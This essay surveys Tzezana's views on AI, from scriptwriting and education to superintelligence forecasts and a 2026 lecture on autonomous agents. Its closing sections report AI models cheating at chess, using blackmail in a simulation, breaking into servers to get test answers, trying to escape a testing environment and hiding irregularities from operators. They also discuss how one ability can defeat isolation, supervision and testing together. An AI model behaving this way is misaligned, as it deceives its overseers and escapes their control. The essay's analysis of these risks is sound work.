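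Tzezana said that once AI could write scripts well, studios would throw the writers out, "and that would be wonderful". He compared the change to YouTube and TikTok, which filled up with rubbish but let ordinary people make things that used to cost tens of thousands of dollars. He expected authors to lose much of their prestige and everyone except the most elite writers to benefit. The YouTube comparison gives some reason to doubt this, because a small minority of channels gets most of the views. Lepp is not an elite writer by his description, and she would have to compete with everyone who can now publish as fast as she does. Amazon had already limited authors to three new books a day.

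### Schools

Tzezana's profile at the Live Forever Club lists education first among his interests, but no dated statement by him about exams, universities or school rules on AI has turned up. According to an undated summary on his Hayadan author page, *Comprehensive coverage*, he had shown a class of schoolchildren how to write books with AI. The summary's place in the list suggests it is from November or early December 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release.

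The column about Kudan gives an idea of what he hoped such lessons would do. He describes workshops where people aged 16 to 70 learn to use chatbots for ideas, criticism of their drafts and proofreading. He says that any writer, however poor, can now have a close editor from beginning to end, and that for about five shekels a day anyone can use writing skills that took human authors decades to acquire.

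Unlike an editor who criticises a draft and leaves the student to rewrite it, a chatbot can also write the essay. Hayadan reported in 2025 on an MIT experiment in which 54 adults wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help while researchers recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and after the first session 83 percent of them could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 11 percent in each of the other groups. The results cast doubt on the five-shekel claim, but they provide little evidence about the workshops because the experiment was small, tested no schoolchildren and did not measure whether anyone's writing improved or worsened.

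## His views on superintelligence and the dangers of AI agents

In January 2023 Israel Hayom asked Tzezana whether the systems that came after ChatGPT would matter more than ChatGPT, and he answered "Definitely." He called ChatGPT a milestone, "but no more than that", on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that does everything better than humans. He expected this to be the greatest revolution in human history.

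### A thousand Einsteins

Tzezana begins his argument by saying that people owe their progress to invention but are slow at it. Most specialise in one field. They gain experience for decades, become less willing to accept new ideas as they age, and then die, so that "everything goes to waste". They also find it hard to share what they know, because nobody can turn one good brain into hundreds of excellent ones that exchange information.

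He thought AI could get around all of these problems. An AGI could learn any subject that a person can, apply knowledge from one field to another, and build on each new insight without years of study. He asked readers to imagine what Einstein would have discovered if he had lived forever. A superintelligence could equal a thousand Einsteins in every field of knowledge, and he expected it to bring more health, prosperity, energy and technology.

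The point about sharing is his strongest. A university needs years to train each new physicist, but a company that has trained one model can run thousands of copies of it if it has enough computers. If one copy makes a mistake because of its training, though, the others will probably make it too, so a thousand copies of one Einstein are worth less than a thousand different physicists who can correct each other.

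Einstein is an awkward example for the point about death. He spent about the last thirty years of his life on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that never worked, while most physicists moved on to quantum mechanics, which he considered incomplete. Another century might not have helped. Tzezana says that older people delay innovation, which implies that their deaths sometimes speed it up. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found some evidence for this in 2019. After a leading life scientist died prematurely, researchers who had not worked with that person published about 8 percent more in the field. An AI that never dies would need another way to drop its wrong ideas. This may be a small problem, since developers can retrain or replace a model.

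Discoveries also depend on experiments. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, using instruments with arms four kilometres long. The project cost more than a billion dollars. A thousand Einsteins might have invented the laser sooner, but people would still have had to build and fund the detectors.

Some experiments are slow however clever the researchers are. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four to design and eight to test on patients. If AI designs drugs a thousand times faster, the four years shrink to a day and a half, but the eight years of testing remain, so the whole process is only 1.5 times as fast. AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test, since about nine in ten that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs, which is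 a big improvement but far less than a thousandfold.

Somebody also has to check the results, which Yaniv Romano, a computer scientist at the Technion, calls the "verification burden". Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026) reports his warning that an AI model can produce a complex result within seconds, while people may need months or years to check it. The burden is lightest in mathematics, where software can check a proof written in a formal language, but no comparable tool exists for a theory of ageing.

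Tzezana mentioned that people find it difficult to put inventions into effect, but he listed this among the shortcomings of human minds. Political problems can also keep an invention from reaching the people who need it. Doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963, and it is cheap, yet measles still kills about 100,000 people a year. Most of them are young children, and many of these children live in places without enough clinics, money or peace. A superintelligence could draw up a better vaccination plan, but a government would still have to carry it out.

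### GPT-3, 2045 and Kurzweil

In the interview, Tzezana made two claims about AGI that are hard to reconcile. He said it was possible to assert that GPT-3, "at least in terms of text, is already AGI". A few answers later, he agreed with a forecast that AGI would arrive around 2045.

The words "in terms of text" remove part of the contradiction, because AGI would also have to handle pictures, sounds and perhaps physical work. But programming is mostly text, and a system with human-level ability in text should have been able to do much more than the ten percent of a programmer's tasks that he thought AI could take over. He probably meant that GPT-3 was general in the sense that it could attempt almost any written task, such as a contract or a limerick, even if it did many of them badly.

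He attributed the date of 2045 to the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, but Kurzweil expects AGI much earlier. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when he expected technology to be advancing so fast that it would irreversibly transform human life. He calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel. The Times of Israel blogger Vincent James Hooper writes that Kurzweil has revised his forecast for the singularity from 2045 to 2029, but Hooper confuses the two events.

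Tzezana was therefore agreeing with a forecast that Kurzweil had not made. Kurzweil's own date for AGI is sixteen years earlier. Tzezana or the newspaper may have made a mistake, since the interviewer had asked when superintelligence would arrive, and 2045 fits Kurzweil's forecast for that much better. If Tzezana said or meant ASI, he gave no date for AGI in the interview.

In the same answer, he cited surveys of AI researchers. He said Asian researchers expected superintelligence within 25 years, while Western researchers tended to name a date around 2060. The wording in Israel Hayom suggests that he helped conduct these surveys, but he did not name them.

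The closest published match is a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 352 researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is close to Tzezana's definition of superintelligence. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2061. Asian respondents put that point about 30 years away, in 2046, and North Americans about 74 years away, in 2090. If Tzezana had this survey in mind, he was roughly right about the Asian respondents, but 2060 was roughly the date for the whole group, and the North Americans' date was much later.

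Researchers' forecasts soon moved towards his date. When Grace's group repeated the question in 2022, the answer was still about 2060, but in the autumn of 2023, after most of a year with ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2,778 researchers gave 2047. The change may not be strong support for Tzezana, because the answers seem to have depended heavily on the wording. In the same survey, researchers gave 2116 as the date when machines would be able to take over every occupation, 69 years later, even though a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job.

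Bengio argued in *Superintelligence*, a blog post responding to a January 2022 newspaper article, that even the best AI researchers can't seriously make such predictions and have no consensus about the pace of progress. By mid-2023 he was giving his own estimate of 5 to 20 years.

### Roni Katzir's objection

Roni Katzir heads a computational linguistics laboratory at Tel Aviv University, where Tzezana also works. In an interview with the business daily Calcalist, published by its English edition, CTech, as *ChatGPT isn't even close to being intelligent* (2023), he rejected the idea that language models were close to AGI. Microsoft researchers had just described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Tzezana had made nearly the same claim about GPT-3, a considerably weaker model.

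Katzir said that the models collect statistics about what texts look like and produce similar sequences without knowing what they are talking about. As evidence, he cited sentences that any child who grows up with Hebrew finds easy, such as (in translation) "The boy Dina saw yesterday and Yossi will meet tomorrow is Danny". Dina saw the same boy Yossi will meet, so changing "saw" to "saw you" breaks the sentence by leaving the boy without a role in its first half. When Katzir and his colleagues tested several models, the models preferred the broken version.

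He conceded that a model could learn the rule from enough text. But he objected that children learn it within a few years, while models had not learned it after training on what he called the equivalent of thousands of years of life. He concluded that models learn in a different and more limited way than people do. He compared language models to aeroplanes, which are useful but do not explain how birds fly.

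The aeroplane comparison supports Tzezana as much as Katzir, because an aeroplane does fly. A thousand artificial Einsteins would only have to make discoveries, which they could do without resembling a human mind. Katzir's objection is stronger in new fields, where a system that needs vast numbers of examples would do badly because there is little to read, however much it knew about everything else.

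By late 2026, AI systems had made discoveries that are hard to reconcile with Katzir's claim that they are bad at generalising. Hayadan has reported that ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude helped solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the singularity has already arrived, and Technion reports that Romano sees evidence for this view. Katzir had accepted that machines might one day become intelligent, but he said the models of 2023 were "really not going in that direction". Their successors, which still learn by predicting text and then go through much more training, did go in that direction. Katzir's point about children still holds, since these models learn from far more words than any child hears. Tzezana overrated GPT-3, and his date of 2045 now looks much too late.

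Tzezana and Katzir disagreed about intelligence, but in 2023 they saw the danger in much the same way. Katzir said that existing models "do not want anything" and that the risk came from people who would use them to do harm, above all by spreading false information. Tzezana said there was currently no reason to worry about AI conquering the world, only about who controlled it. He meant governments that spy on their citizens and companies that build in a bias.

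### The Silicon Club lecture

On 12 October 2026, Tzezana spoke to the technology executives of the Silicon Club about a different danger, that of AI agents. These are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, such as using software, with little human direction. The meeting was titled "Surrounded by robots: the dangers in autonomous AI systems". Blizovsky introduces him as co-founder and chief research officer of the SHIELD.ai Institute, which works on AI safety.

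The ancient hunting traps he opened with are called desert kites because they looked like toy kites to British pilots flying over them in the 1920s. The traps worked because gazelles tend to run alongside a low wall rather than jump over it. In Tzezana's comparison, each improvement in AI looks limited and useful on its own, and the danger appears when the abilities, including the ability to plan, come together.

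The length of agents' tasks is a good example. Suppose that an agent behaves acceptably in 999 of every 1,000 actions. If each action carries the same independent risk, the chance that it does something unacceptable at least once is about 1 percent over ten actions and about 63 percent over 1,000. The risk rises only because the owner lets the agent work for longer, which is also what makes it useful. If the owner has also given it passwords and internet access, a mistake can do more damage.

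The comparison describes people's reactions less well, because many have noticed the walls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* covers a report that Anthropic published on 4 June 2026. The company warned that the next breakthrough, perhaps two years away, could produce a model powerful enough to evade human control entirely, and it urged its rivals to help build an international system of AI arms control. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in an essay that AI systems would soon be smarter than people in important fields, including AI development. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler discussed the essay in *שוליית הקוסם ומרוץ הבינה המלאכותית* ("The sorcerer's apprentice and the AI race"), a column for the Israeli site People and Computers.

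Both companies kept developing AI, although they could see where it might lead. Competition explains this better than a lack of suspicion, since a company that stops alone may fall behind. Tzezana had described this pressure years earlier in his talk at the Bloomfield Science Museum, saying that everyone was in a race to improve AI.

As evidence, he told the executives about experiments in which AI cheated at chess or used blackmail in a simulation, and about a real intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called for several layers of protection: isolation, supervision and safety testing.

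Isolation means running an agent where it cannot reach the internet or other people's computers. This is practical during development, but customers usually want an agent to handle their email, files or purchases, so a company has to give up some isolation to sell it. Supervision means that people or other software watch the agent and can stop it. People are slow at this, and Romano's verification burden also applies. Safety testing can reveal bad behaviour before release if the agent behaves the same way during the tests as it will afterwards.

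Using isolation, supervision and testing together makes sense because, if each misses one dangerous action in ten and they fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But the same ability can defeat more than one layer. Hayadan reported that a new Anthropic model had tried to escape from a closed testing environment and had hidden irregularities from its operators. A model that can do both weakens all three layers at once, so the true figure could be much worse.

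### Has he changed his mind?

In 2023 Tzezana mainly asked who controls AI, and he said that AI "has no will of its own". That view doesn't cover the case he discussed on the radio in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into servers to find the answers to a test. OpenAI had built the models and was running the test, so it was clearly supposed to be in control, but Maariv quotes him as saying that all the security people had chased after the model to stop it.

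His comparison with "a desperate student" suggests how this can happen without any wish to do harm. A student who steals the exam paper wants a good mark and may have nothing against the university. Similarly, a model whose training rewarded high scores may break in to get one, even if it feels no desperation, unless something in its training or surroundings prevents it.

Tzezana's two positions are compatible, and he does not say in any dated source that he changed his mind. In 2023, he said there was "currently" no reason to worry about AI itself. ChatGPT could then only write replies in a chat window, so it had few ways to do damage without a person's help. The agents he described in 2026 can act on other computers. He was also interested in the problem before the lecture. Hayadan's collection of articles, *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, includes one about AI cheating at chess, apparently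 from the first half of 2025, with an illustration by him.

His museum talk is harder to reconcile with the lecture. The talk is undated, but he mentioned Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, so he gave it no earlier than September 2017. According to Hayadan, he said that an AI with desires of its own was about fifty years away and that nobody needed to fear AI escaping human control "in the coming decades". At most about nine years later, he was warning executives about agents that are difficult to control.
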